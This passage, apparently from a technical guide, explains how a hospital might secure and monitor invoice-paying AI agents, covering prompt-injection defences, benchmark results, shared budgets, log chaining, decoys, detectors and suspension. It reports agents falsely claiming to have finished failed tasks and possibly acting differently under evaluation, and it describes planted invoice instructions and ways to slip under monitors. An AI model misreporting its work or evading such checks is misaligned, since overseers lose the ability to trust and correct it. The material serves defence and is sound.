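As with a key in a security chip, a hijacked agent can still use the broker but cannot take the key away. However, the broker is a more attractive target, because breaking into it exposes the keys of all 50 agents. It therefore needs its own machine and very few administrators.

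### When the decision point does not answer

An enforcement point that gets no answer from the decision point can refuse the request (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). Payments should fail closed, because otherwise an attacker could overload the decision point and then pay any amount. The agents schedule about 100 payments an hour, and staff can submit those later if the decision point is down. Programmers sometimes make a system fail open by accident, with code that catches an error in the check and then forwards the request anyway.

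Reading invoices is less risky, so the hospital might let reads continue for 15 minutes without the decision point. The enforcement point can check the signed envelope itself and use its latest revocation list. Payments cannot continue because they depend on the running total. A hospital might reasonably fail open when a nurse needs a patient's allergy record in an emergency, and review the access afterwards, but the invoice agent has no comparable emergency.

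### Rules on single calls

Much of the research on these checks uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data. It contains 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). The two main measures are how often the agent carries out the attacker's instruction and how often it completes the user's task.

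*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call. Its rules either allow or forbid calls, and both kinds can have conditions. Unlike in Kroehl's format, a rule that forbids payments above $5,000 would block only those payments. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason so the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

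A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for both. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

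To stop the model from adding that permission too, a conventional solver compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. The change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval. A planted instruction can therefore mislead the model into proposing wider permissions, but the model cannot grant them.

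With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and left task completion roughly unchanged. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every proposed expansion of the rules, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the initial rules stayed fixed, and none succeeded when a careful person reviewed the rules. Only 6% of updates needed approval. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

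These results exclude two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. Shi and colleagues also give no figure for delay. Comparing a call with a list of rules takes little computation, but having a model write and update the rules adds model calls to each task.

Progent can run inside the agent's code or as a proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy is easier to install, since the user only changes two addresses in the agent's settings. But it cannot check tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools never reach it.

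### Rules over the history of calls

Rules that check each call separately don't take earlier calls into account, so agent 17 could pay the $3,200 glove invoice at 10:14 and again at 15:30. To stop the second payment, the checker has to keep a record of which invoices the agents have already paid.

Zhou and Zhang describe three systems that keep such a memory. SEAgent searches a graph of the agents' interactions for forbidden patterns. Palumbo and colleagues record events in a similar graph and check them against rules written in Datalog, a logic language. VIGIL checks the order of events and how values pass from one call to another. In the hospital, such rules could require the agent to read an invoice before paying it, allow only one payment per invoice, and block outgoing messages after the agent has read a supplier's bank details.

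The memory must cover all 50 agents. If each agent's checker stored only that agent's history, agent 17 and agent 31 could each pay the same invoice once. The checker must also treat "INV-0442" and "inv 442" as the same invoice, so it should use the payment system's internal number instead of text supplied by the agent. It can apply its rules only to events it observes, so a payment that a clerk makes by hand must enter the same history, or an agent could pay that invoice again.

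### Tracking where data came from

A third method checks where the data behind a call came from. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL, a system from 2025, does this with two language models. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request without reading any outside content. A quarantined model extracts information from that content but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan step by step, records where each value came from, and checks the rules before every tool call.

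CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that this language still has features that make information flow hard to analyse, such as errors that change which step runs next. It recommends a simpler, purpose-built language.

Fides, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, attaches labels to data. One label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and another lists who may read it. If a value z is computed from x and y, its label combines theirs:

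ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

A value z that combines x and y is untrusted if either input is untrusted. Only people who may read both inputs may read z. For example, if accounts staff and auditors may read x, and accounts staff and the supplier may read y, only accounts staff may read z.

Fides then applies two main rules to tool calls. An action with consequences may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. A message may go out only if all its recipients are allowed to read its contents. To keep the decision free of untrusted influence, Fides hides untrusted text from the planning model and shows it only the name of a variable. A glove payment would work like this:

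1. The planning model requests the new invoice and receives the name `#invoice`, but not the text.
2. It has a quarantined model extract the amount, which Fides stores as `#amount`, also labelled untrusted.
3. It calls the payment tool with the glove firm's number from the hospital's supplier records and `#amount`.
4. Fides checks the labels, puts in the real amount and makes the call.

A sentence planted in the invoice cannot make the planning model pay somebody else, because that model never reads it. But it can still make the quarantined model report $4,900 instead of $3,200. A stricter rule could require a trusted amount, but then Fides would block every payment whose amount came from an invoice. The hospital could compare the amount with its own purchase order, or allow untrusted amounts up to the $5,000 ceiling and accept the remaining risk.

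For some tasks, such as doing whatever an email requests, the planning model has to learn something about the content before it can plan. Fides can show the model the whole text and then block actions with consequences, or it can reveal only a single yes-or-no answer. A short answer leaves an attacker little room for instructions, but Zhou and Zhang point out that one word may determine whether a confidential draft leaves the organisation. The system still has to check that the source of the answer has the authority to make that decision.

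### What tracking costs

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o in 2025. They compared it with a basic agent, both with and without the label checks:

| Measure | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
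| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The completion figures come from runs without attacks. Hiding text was not enough by itself, because 21 attacks succeeded against Fides when Costa and colleagues turned the checks off. The zero counts of successful attacks are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack used. A hospital would have to label its data without knowing which fields an attacker will use.

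Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also built Fides, repeated the comparison with newer models in February 2026. Their agent, Prudentia, shows the planning model the labels and rules so that the model can avoid plans that would need approval. Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a document once. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user approves the email instead of each of the ten actions.

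With GPT-5, Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks without any human approval, compared with 57.1% for Fides and 35.1% for a basic agent that needed approval for every action with consequences. Across all the tasks each agent completed, Prudentia needed an average of 7 approvals, Fides 41 and the basic agent 52. With GPT-4o, however, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than Fides, so the extra planning seems to help only with a capable model. The comparison assumes that people approve every harmless request and reject every malicious one.

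Kolluri and colleagues counted turns (rounds of model output) rather than time. On banking tasks with GPT-4o, a basic agent with label checks took 2.9 turns, Fides 4.5 and Prudentia 6.2. If a turn takes two seconds, Fides would add about three seconds per task to the basic agent's time, and Prudentia about seven. The model charges were 0.4, 1.5 and 3.9 cents per task. For the hospital's 1,000 payments a day, the daily totals would be about $4, $15 and $39, which are small compared with the cost of one false payment.

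### Attacks that adapt to the defence

AgentDojo's planted instructions never change, so a defence can do well by blocking that particular wording. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, had a language model rewrite each instruction six times, using only the information on which versions had worked. Here are their results for three of the models they tested, combined across the banking, Slack and travel tasks:

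| Model and measure | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, tasks completed | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded | 34.7% | 3.6% | 0.3% or less |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, tasks completed | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, attacks succeeded | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, tasks completed | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, attacks succeeded | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

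Both defences resisted the rewritten attacks well, but CaMeL lowered task completion by 30 to 51 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that CaMeL keeps performance comparable. Progent lowered completion by 5 to 11 points on these tasks and by far more on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended shopping, coding and household tasks, where completion fell from 46.7% to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rules generated from the initial request apparently work poorly when a task develops in unexpected ways.

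None of these results comes from the strongest models of late 2026, which may perform better under the restrictions. The invoice agent's work is also more predictable than AgentDyn's tasks, and people wrote its rules in advance. But one finding applies directly to the invoice agent, because it regularly takes details from outside documents. Attacks worked more often when the user left details to outside data, as in "pay the bill in this file". With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, AgentDojo's original attacks succeeded in 63.9% of such cases, against 43.3% when the request specified everything.

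The hospital should start with fixed rules on single calls, since they suit repetitive work and cost little. The hospital also needs a history of paid invoices. The payee's source is worth tracking too, since the payee should always come from the supplier records. Tracking the source of every value would make more sense for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can send messages.

### One budget for several agents

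Two sub-agents that each have the $40,000 daily limit can together pay out $80,000 a day unless the payment system counts both sub-agents' payments against agent 17's budget. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names limits on combined totals as one of the main unsolved problems in its field.

Even with a shared budget, the two sub-agents can overspend. Suppose the shared total is $36,000 when both request a $4,000 payment at the same moment. The checker reads $36,000 for the first request and finds that the payment fits. Before it records that payment, it reads $36,000 again for the second request. Both payments go through, and the total reaches $44,000.

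To prevent this, the payment system must check the remaining budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step. In a database, a single command can do both:

```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET reserved = reserved + 4000
WHERE agent = 'agent-17'
  AND day = '2026-12-07'
  AND paid + reserved + 4000 <= 40000;
```

The database locks agent 17's row while it runs the command. The first request changes the row and reserves $4,000. The second request waits for the lock. When it runs, the sum would be $44,000, so the command changes nothing and the payment system refuses the payment. All servers must use the same row. If two servers kept separate copies and synchronised them every minute, the sub-agents could overspend within that minute.

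The same method can limit all 50 agents as a group. The hospital could add a row for the group with a limit of $1 million a day, half of what the individual limits together allow. Each payment would then have to reserve money in both rows or in neither.

### A payment that times out

Sometimes the payment system sends a payment to the bank and gets no reply. The bank may have made the payment, rejected it or never received it. Zhou and Zhang argue that the system should keep the money reserved until it knows which. An afternoon with two sub-agents, A and B, might look like this:

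| Time | Event | Paid | Reserved | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Starting position | $30,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 14:01 | A reserves $5,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 14:01 | B reserves $3,200 | $30,000 | $8,200 | $1,800 |
| 14:02 | The bank confirms A's payment | $35,000 | $3,200 | $1,800 |
| 14:03 | B's payment times out | $35,000 | $3,200 | $1,800 |
| 14:05 | A requests $4,000 and the system refuses | $35,000 | $3,200 | $1,800 |
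| 14:20 | The bank reports that B's payment failed | $35,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

If the system had released the $3,200 at 14:03, A's request at 14:05 would have passed. If the bank had also made B's payment, the actual total would have been $42,200. Keeping the reservation, however, makes A wait 15 minutes to make a legitimate payment, so the payment system should query the bank promptly and pass the case to staff if the bank cannot answer.

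Retrying is dangerous for a similar reason. If the first attempt worked and B sends the payment again, the glove firm gets $6,400. The usual solution is to give both attempts the same identifier, so the bank can recognise the repeat and pay only once. That works for ordinary software, which repeats exactly the same request. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. It might split the $3,200 into two payments of $1,600 or switch to another payment tool, and each new request would get a new identifier.

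The payment system should therefore create the identifier from the supplier and invoice numbers, and refuse any further payment on an invoice while an earlier one is unresolved. This blocks the split payments as well as the exact repeat. Withdrawing agent 17's credential would also prevent a retry, but it would not cancel the original payment or show whether the bank made it.

### Trying every route without a credential

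To test complete mediation, staff list every route by which someone could create a payment and try each one without a valid credential. They write a first draft of the list from the vendor's documentation, the firewall rules and the list of database accounts. They then compare a month of payments with the enforcement point's log and the record of payments made by hand. If a payment appears in neither, it used a route missing from the staff's list.

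They run the attempts from agent 17's own machine, because the firewall may treat an administrator's laptop differently:

| Route | Attempt | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Payment gateway | A $1 payment with no credential | Refusal |
| Payment gateway | The same payment with yesterday's credential | Refusal |
| Payment system's direct address | A $1 payment that skips the gateway | No connection |
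| Older version of the payment interface | A $1 payment with no credential | Refusal or no connection |
| Staff payment page | Login with the agent's account | Refusal |
| Folder for bulk payments | A file containing one $1 payment | No permission to write, and no payment |
| Payment database | A new payment record | No connection |
| Vendor's support account | Login from the agent's machine | No connection |

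Staff first send a valid $1 payment through the gateway, since a system that is switched off would pass every test in the table. They then stop the decision point and send another valid payment, which must fail. They make these attempts in a copy of the payment system, but the copy may lack an old interface or a forgotten account that exists on the live system. They therefore repeat the connection and login attempts on the live system, without sending any payments. If the agent's machine can connect to the live database, staff should close that route even if the database rejects the login, because a single leaked password would be enough to bypass every other check.

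## Detecting access outside the domain and raising alerts

When an enforcement point refuses agent 17's request for a payroll file, the file is safe, but the agent is still running. If a planted instruction caused the request, the agent's next action could be a forged payment that the envelope permits. The monitor therefore has to alert staff to the refusal and look for signs of trouble among permitted requests.

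### Four signals and what each one proves

| Signal | Example from agent 17 | What it proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request | A request for payroll data | Someone with agent 17's key asked for something outside the envelope | Harm through permitted requests or unchecked routes |
| Forbidden sequence | Three payments of $4,900 to one supplier within an hour | The sequence happened, perhaps for a good reason | Sequences that nobody wrote a rule for |
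| Unusual pattern | 4,000 supplier records read in a day instead of the usual 300 | Today differs from the past | Slow changes, and attacks that resemble normal work |
| Use of a decoy | A login with a fake payroll password | Someone used an item that has no legitimate purpose | Attackers who never come across a decoy |

Operators can be certain that a request was refused without knowing the cause. As with patient records, a single request for payroll data justifies an alert, because invoice work never requires that data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prioritising incidents in which a safeguard triggers or a reviewer denies an action.

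The monitor must also check whether the refused request had a valid signature, because anyone who can reach the enforcement point can send a request that claims to come from agent 17. A bad signature should raise a separate alert about an unknown sender. If the monitor attributed the request to agent 17, an outsider could get the agent shut down just by using its name.

The payment system already blocks sequences that are always wrong, such as two payments on one invoice, so the monitor handles those that are sometimes legitimate. Three payments of $4,900 could cover three deliveries, or someone could have split a $14,700 invoice to stay below the ceiling. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that adds each event to the agent's history and tests every rule against the whole history. If the agent breaks a rule, the monitor pauses it, undoes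 the action or passes the case to a person. It also keeps a count for rules it cannot settle yet, such as one requiring a delivery confirmation within two days of payment.

An unusual pattern is the weakest evidence, since agent 17 might read 4,000 supplier records for a yearly review someone requested. But it can reveal an attack nobody anticipated. It is less useful against an impostor who behaves like the real agent, or against the forged $4,900 invoice from earlier, which looks like any other payment.

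### Decoy records and credentials

A decoy is a fake record or credential that no legitimate task requires. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that any use of one is therefore a clear violation, and that a stolen decoy credential can raise an alarm even if nobody noticed the break-in. The hospital could leave a fake payroll password in a file on agent 17's machine. If anyone tries it, the payroll system refuses the login and alerts staff.

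*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of catching a thief this way. If the thief finds m real credentials and k decoys, and picks one at random, then

P(alert) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the alarm fails. With four real credentials, six decoys and a 5% failure rate, the hospital would catch the thief 57% of the time. If it moved the four real credentials to the secret broker described earlier, only decoys would remain on the machine, and the figure would rise to 95%.

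The formula assumes that the thief cannot tell which credentials are real. Decoys made from a template are often easy to spot. *PHANTOM* gives the example of an Amazon cloud key with a default region and a generic user name, which a skilled attacker would recognise as fake. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* instead generates decoys from the character patterns of real credentials, but the tools around them may still reveal which credential works.

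Decoy records need to be somewhere the agents have no reason to look. If the hospital added a fake supplier to the list that its 50 agents read every morning, they would all set off the alarm. A payroll record for a fake employee is a better choice, because the agents never need it to process invoices. Backup programs and the hospital's own security scanners may still read it, so staff have to exempt them from the alarm. A thief who takes over the backup account could then read the decoy without being detected by it.

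### What a log record must hold

To investigate an alert, staff need to know which agent acted, with which credential, under which limits and for whom. Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, propose log records that contain the agent's identifier, the credentials it presented, hashes of its inputs, any collaborating agents, and the policy version behind the decision. A record of agent 17's payroll request could look like this:

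| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record number | 251,690 |
| Time | 7 December 2026, 10:31:07, by the log server's clock |
| Agent | invoice-agent-17, with the hash of its public key |
| Credential | Serial number agent17-20261207-01 |
| Envelope | Version 12, with its hash |
| Principal | Hospital group, with the payables supervisor as the responsible person |
| Delegation | None (for a sub-agent, every agent in the chain) |
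| Request | Read payroll, with the hash of the full request |
| Decision | DENY, because of the "forbid" grant for reading payroll |
| Outcome | No data returned |
| Previous record | Hash of record 251,689 |

The enforcement point should fill in these fields from what it has verified, never from the agent's own description. The envelope hash must come from the envelope the enforcement point actually used. Then, if the finance department lowers the payment limit at noon and a payment passes at 12:05 under the old limit, the record will show the mistake.

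The log should contain the credential's serial number but not the credential itself, because a leaked log could otherwise give a thief working credentials. Hashing the inputs also keeps some sensitive data out of the log, although a hash does not conceal a short value. For example, an amount up to $5,000 has only 500,000 possible values in cents, so anyone could hash them all and find the match.

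A million records a day, at about a kilobyte each, take up about a gigabyte, which is cheap to store. The model's full context would take far more space. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that such logs can be large and repetitive, which makes useful information harder to find. The hospital could store the model's text separately for a shorter time and keep only a hash of that text in the main record.

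### Chaining the log

An intruder who can edit the log could turn the payroll request into an ordinary invoice read. A hash chain exposes such changes because each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

```text
h1 = SHA-256(starting value, record 1)
h2 = SHA-256(h1, record 2)
h3 = SHA-256(h2, record 3)
```

If the intruder changes record 2, its hash no longer matches h2, which the log stored with record 3. Deleting, inserting or reordering records also breaks the chain.

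However, nothing in this calculation is secret, so an intruder with write access can change record 2 and recalculate every hash from h2 onward to make the altered chain consistent. The intruder can also delete the last hundred records, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

The log server must publish the latest hash and record number in a place that the agent and its machine cannot change, such as an account with an outside timestamping service. An auditor recalculates the chain up to that record and compares the result with the published hash. If the server publishes once a minute, an intruder can rewrite only the records added since the last publication, about 1,700 at most, without detection.

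The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend holding any request to delete log records until a person approves it. This makes tampering harder, and the hash chain reveals tampering that happens anyway.

A hash chain cannot prove that a record was true or complete when the log server wrote it. A payment that the enforcement point never logs leaves no gap in the chain. Staff should therefore repeat the earlier comparison with the payment system's own records every day, although an administrator who controls both the log and those records could falsify them together.

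### Using the declared scope as a baseline

To recognise unusual behaviour, the monitor needs a definition of normal. Huang and colleagues propose starting with the agent's identity document, which states its purpose and lists the tools it may use. The monitor compares the agent's activity with both. In their example, an agent that normally answers product questions starts looking for agents that handle internal financial audits, or tries to reach payroll databases. If the monitor learned what is normal from past activity, it would have no data on a new agent, and if someone hijacked an agent in its first week, the monitor would treat the attack as normal.

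Agent 17's envelope already contains such a declaration, with the purpose "Process supplier invoices". The monitor can compare this purpose with activity that the envelope does not control. If agent 17 searches the hospital's internal directory for payroll services, the search might not break any access rule, but it has nothing to do with invoices.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, object that Huang and colleagues store the hash of an agent's model only as a label, which an outside issuer vouches for. If someone replaced the model, nothing would check the label against the agent's behaviour. They propose a formal coherence check between an agent's registered configuration and its observed behaviour over a period W. In its simplest form, the check fails if at least one measured attribute a satisfies

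|observed_a(W) − baseline_a| > τ_a

where τ_a is the tolerance for that attribute. In their worked example, a trading agent has a baseline response time of 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15. The tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. When the agent starts taking 280 milliseconds, it is 80 above the baseline, and its owner gets an alert.

Ramil and colleagues prove that the check detects a replaced model if the replacement pushes at least one attribute beyond its tolerance. The proof doesn't show how often real replacements do this, and they report no experiment. An attacker who keeps every attribute within tolerance escapes detection.

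Measuring more attributes makes escape harder but adds false alarms. If an attribute follows a normal distribution, 0.27% of its values will fall more than three standard deviations from the average by chance. Checking ten attributes daily for each of the hospital's 50 agents would therefore produce about 1.4 false alarms a day.

Short periods produce noisy figures, and long ones delay detection. The trading agent's period is 30 days. If its response time were a plain average over that period, a replacement that responded in 280 milliseconds would take 17 days to push the average past the tolerance. Agent 17 makes about 2,000 requests an hour, so the hospital can use much shorter periods.

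Learned baselines can supplement the declared one if they cover enough variety. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested a monitor that records the normal range of various statistics and raises an alarm when a program leaves that range. For programs that play the video game Seaquest, the monitor raised false alarms in 9% of unchanged runs after learning from 5 examples, 6% after 10 and 3% after 20. On a task that adjusts computing capacity to demand, the false-alarm rate was 18% after 10 similar examples but 1% after 10 varied ones. The hospital should therefore include quiet days and month-ends in its baseline. It should also record real work, not just tests, because agents may behave differently during evaluations.

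The same monitor raised an alarm in 73% of cases in which a changed Seaquest program kept at least half its performance. A harmless update to the invoice-lookup tool could likewise set off alerts for all 50 agents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating monitors on a regular schedule and after major changes.

### How well detectors have performed

Three evaluations tested how well detectors recognise attacks or abnormal sequences in agents' tool calls. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trained several classifiers on the text of tool calls and responses. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used normal runs to derive rules about the order of tools and the conditions for using them, then had a language model check new runs against those rules. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*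 (Del Rosario, 2026) trained a small language model on security data and had it judge records of agents' work.

| Evaluation | Data | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions, some held back for testing | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Zavrak, ATBench | 502 normal and 497 attacked sessions, some held back for testing | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, procurement | 300 abnormal runs, plus normal ones | 93.3% | About 6% |
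| Del Rosario | 15 harmless and 15 malicious records | 60.0% | 66.7% |

Zavrak's rates are for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Liu and colleagues' rates are for the model GPT-OSS-120B, and their false-alarm rate follows from the precision and detection rate they report.

The procurement test, which used a simulated agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer, is the closest to the hospital's case. The detector caught all 150 runs in which the agent used tools in an unfamiliar order. It caught 130 of 150 runs in which the order was familiar but the content was wrong, such as a service purchase sent to the equipment division. The same model without the rules caught 13 of those 150. When a technology company's own security testers altered the order of another agent's work, the detector caught 132 of 140 cases, but Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for that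 test.

Zavrak's results are less encouraging for an agent that makes payments. Another of the detectors, a neural network, had a detection rate of 86.9% when an attacker changed both the arguments of tool calls and the responses, but only 36.8% when the attacker changed just the arguments. Replacing a payee or amount is a change of this second kind. The detectors also judge a session only after it ends, when the money may already be gone.

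Detectors needed the text of the calls to work well. Zavrak measured how well a detector ranks attacked sessions above normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The neural network scored 0.917 with the text, but 0.64 with only tool names, response lengths and similar details. One detector scored 0.898 without the text, but only because the same tasks occurred in its training and test data. A hospital considering buying a detector should ask whether the vendor tested it on new tasks.

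Del Rosario's model cleared none of the 15 harmless records, labelling ten "malicious" and five "suspicious". It mistook a workflow that queried a database, created a PDF and emailed a report for data theft. Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. The rates are rough estimates because there were only 30 records.

Rules and learned detectors also make different errors. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) compared them on computer security logs rather than agent activity. Wazuh, a conventional security tool, found 16 of 51 anomalies and raised one false alarm among 24 normal cases. A small language model found 45 and raised two false alarms.

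### Ten bad requests in a million

A false-alarm rate that looks low can still bury the real alerts. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 1999. Suppose the hospital's agents make 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 10 are bad. A detector catches 99% of bad requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones:

| Requests | Number | Alerts |
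|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | About 1,000 |

Only about 1% of the alerts are real. At five minutes each, staff would need 84 hours a day to examine them all. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the share of requests that are bad. For half the alerts to be real, the detector can raise only 9.9 false alarms among 999,990 harmless requests, which is about 1 in 100,000. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly help, because it would add only 0.1 real alerts a day.

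The detectors in the evaluations above have false-alarm rates of 6% or more. However, they classify whole sessions, and the hospital has far fewer sessions than requests. If each of the 1,000 daily payments counted as one session, a 6% rate would produce 60 false alerts a day. If one session a day were bad, about 1 alert in 65 would be real.

A monitor with a stricter alert threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more real problems. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that looks for agents stuck in repeated steps. At a setting with no false alarms in the test, it caught only 11.3% of failed tasks. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that operate desktop computers. The operator chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, then calibrates the monitor to stay within it. Both monitors looked for failed tasks rather than attacks. In *CURA*, 64 of 71 failed runs ended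 with the agent claiming that it had finished, so a monitor should not rely on the agent's own account.

Exact rules avoid much of the problem of false alarms, because harmless invoice work almost never triggers the rule against reading payroll data. Each alert from that rule therefore deserves attention, however many harmless requests the agents make.

Grouping alerts makes weaker signals more useful. Suppose the monitor counts alerts for each agent in each clock hour and notifies staff only when a count reaches eight. With 50 agents and ten hours a day, the 1,000 daily false alerts average two per group. If they occur at random, staff would receive only about one false notification every two days. An attacker who makes all ten bad requests through one agent within the same clock hour would almost always produce the eight alerts needed to notify staff.

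This calculation holds only if false alerts are independent. A new invoice layout could trigger hundreds of false alerts in an hour, so the monitor should also combine alerts that share a cause. An attacker could stay below the threshold by spreading ten requests over ten agents.

Severity levels let staff deal with the clearest evidence first. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts a method from safety-critical industries that ranks faults by their consequences. Fixed rules then direct each failure to the right response without a person having to classify it. The hospital could use three levels:

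| Level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | A signed request for payroll or patient records, or any use of a decoy | The monitor phones the person on duty |
| Same day | Eight unusual-pattern alerts for one agent in an hour, or three payments just under $5,000 to one supplier | The payables supervisor examines the case |
| Weekly | Refusals at the daily limit, or isolated unusual-pattern alerts | The security team reads a summary |

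An urgent alert could also suspend the agent automatically. Staff should review the weekly summary even when nothing seems wrong, because a slow attack might appear only there.

### Timing a planted request

To test the whole chain from request to response, staff send a request that should raise an urgent alert and measure how long the response takes:

1. Create a payroll record for an employee who does not exist, and set it up as a decoy. If the enforcement point fails, no real data leaks, and the decoy should still raise an alarm.
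2. Without warning the person on duty, have agent 17's harness request the record with the agent's real key and credential. Bypass the model, because it might ignore a planted instruction and never send the request.
3. Record when the enforcement point refuses the request, when the monitor raises the alert and when a person opens it.
4. Ask that person to identify the agent, credential, envelope version and principal from the alert and its log record.

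A successful test might produce these times:

| Time | Event | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:00 | The harness sends the request | 0 seconds |
| 14:05:00 | The enforcement point refuses and logs it | Less than 1 second |
| 14:05:12 | The monitor phones the person on duty | 12 seconds |
| 14:08:40 | The person opens the alert | 3 minutes 40 seconds |

The hospital should set the acceptable time in advance, based on what an agent could do in that time. At the rate limit of 4,000 requests an hour, agent 17 could make another 244 requests in 3 minutes and 40 seconds. It could also spend its whole daily budget, so the budget limit would protect the hospital's money better than the alert.

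Staff should repeat the test at lunchtime, during a shift change and while the monitor is handling a burst of routine alerts. In the copy of the payment system, they should also try a decoy password and a sequence of payments just under the ceiling. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends minimising the mean time to detection and recording how many missed and false alerts are acceptable. The mean excludes planted requests that nobody notices, because they have no detection time, so staff should also report how many were missed.

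## Suspending the agent and withdrawing its authority

Agent 17's payroll request could have come from a bug, a planted instruction or a stolen key. Each needs a different repair, but the first steps are the same and easy to reverse, so the person on duty who opens the alert can take them before knowing the cause.

### From holding a payment to reinstating the agent

| Step | What happens to agent 17 | Who decides |
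|---|---|---|
| Hold | The payment system sets aside the agent's unsent payments | Automatic |
| Narrow | The agent can read invoices but not pay them | Automatic |
| Suspend | Every enforcement point refuses the agent's requests | Automatic for urgent alerts, otherwise the person on duty |
| Revoke | The issuer cancels the agent's credentials and those it passed on, and stops renewing them | The person on duty, or automatic if a copied key is in use |
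| Preserve evidence | Software copies the logs, the tools and the machine's memory | Automatic, then a person checks the copies |
| Repair | Staff remove the cause | The security team |
| Reinstate | The agent gets a new key and credential | The payables supervisor and the security team |

An urgent alert can lead directly to suspension. Narrowing the agent's authority suits weaker evidence, such as three payments just under $5,000 to one supplier. Nobody can edit a token after the issuer has signed it, so the enforcement point applies the stricter limits itself until the issuer supplies a new token.

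Staff can reverse a suspension by changing a single setting, but to restore an agent after revocation they must issue new credentials. If a key may have been stolen, or if an outside service cannot read the hospital's suspension setting, staff should revoke the credentials immediately. They must also block renewal in the issuer's register, or agent 17 could obtain a new token.

The harness keeps the model's current conversation in memory, so shutting down the machine would erase it. Staff should therefore disconnect the machine from the network, pause it and copy its memory. That copy may contain the agent's private key, so it needs the same protection as the key.

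If the cause was a planted instruction, staff remove the invoice and find out which of the other 49 agents have read it. If someone stole the key, staff issue a new one and find out how the old one leaked. Agent 17 could then restart with a $500 payment limit for a day. Its running total must carry over, because a reset would give it a second $40,000 to spend on the same day.

### The cost of stopping an innocent agent

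Let p be the probability that an alert is real, L the loss that a suspension would prevent, and C the cost of suspending an innocent agent. Suspension is worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + L)

Agent 17 schedules about two payments an hour, and other agents can take over its queue. If a mistaken suspension costs $200 in staff time and a hijacked agent could still pay out $10,000, the hospital should suspend the agent whenever the alert has more than a 2% chance of being real. An alert about a signed request for payroll data is well above that threshold, but one from the detector in the earlier example falls below it because only about 1% of that detector's alerts are real.

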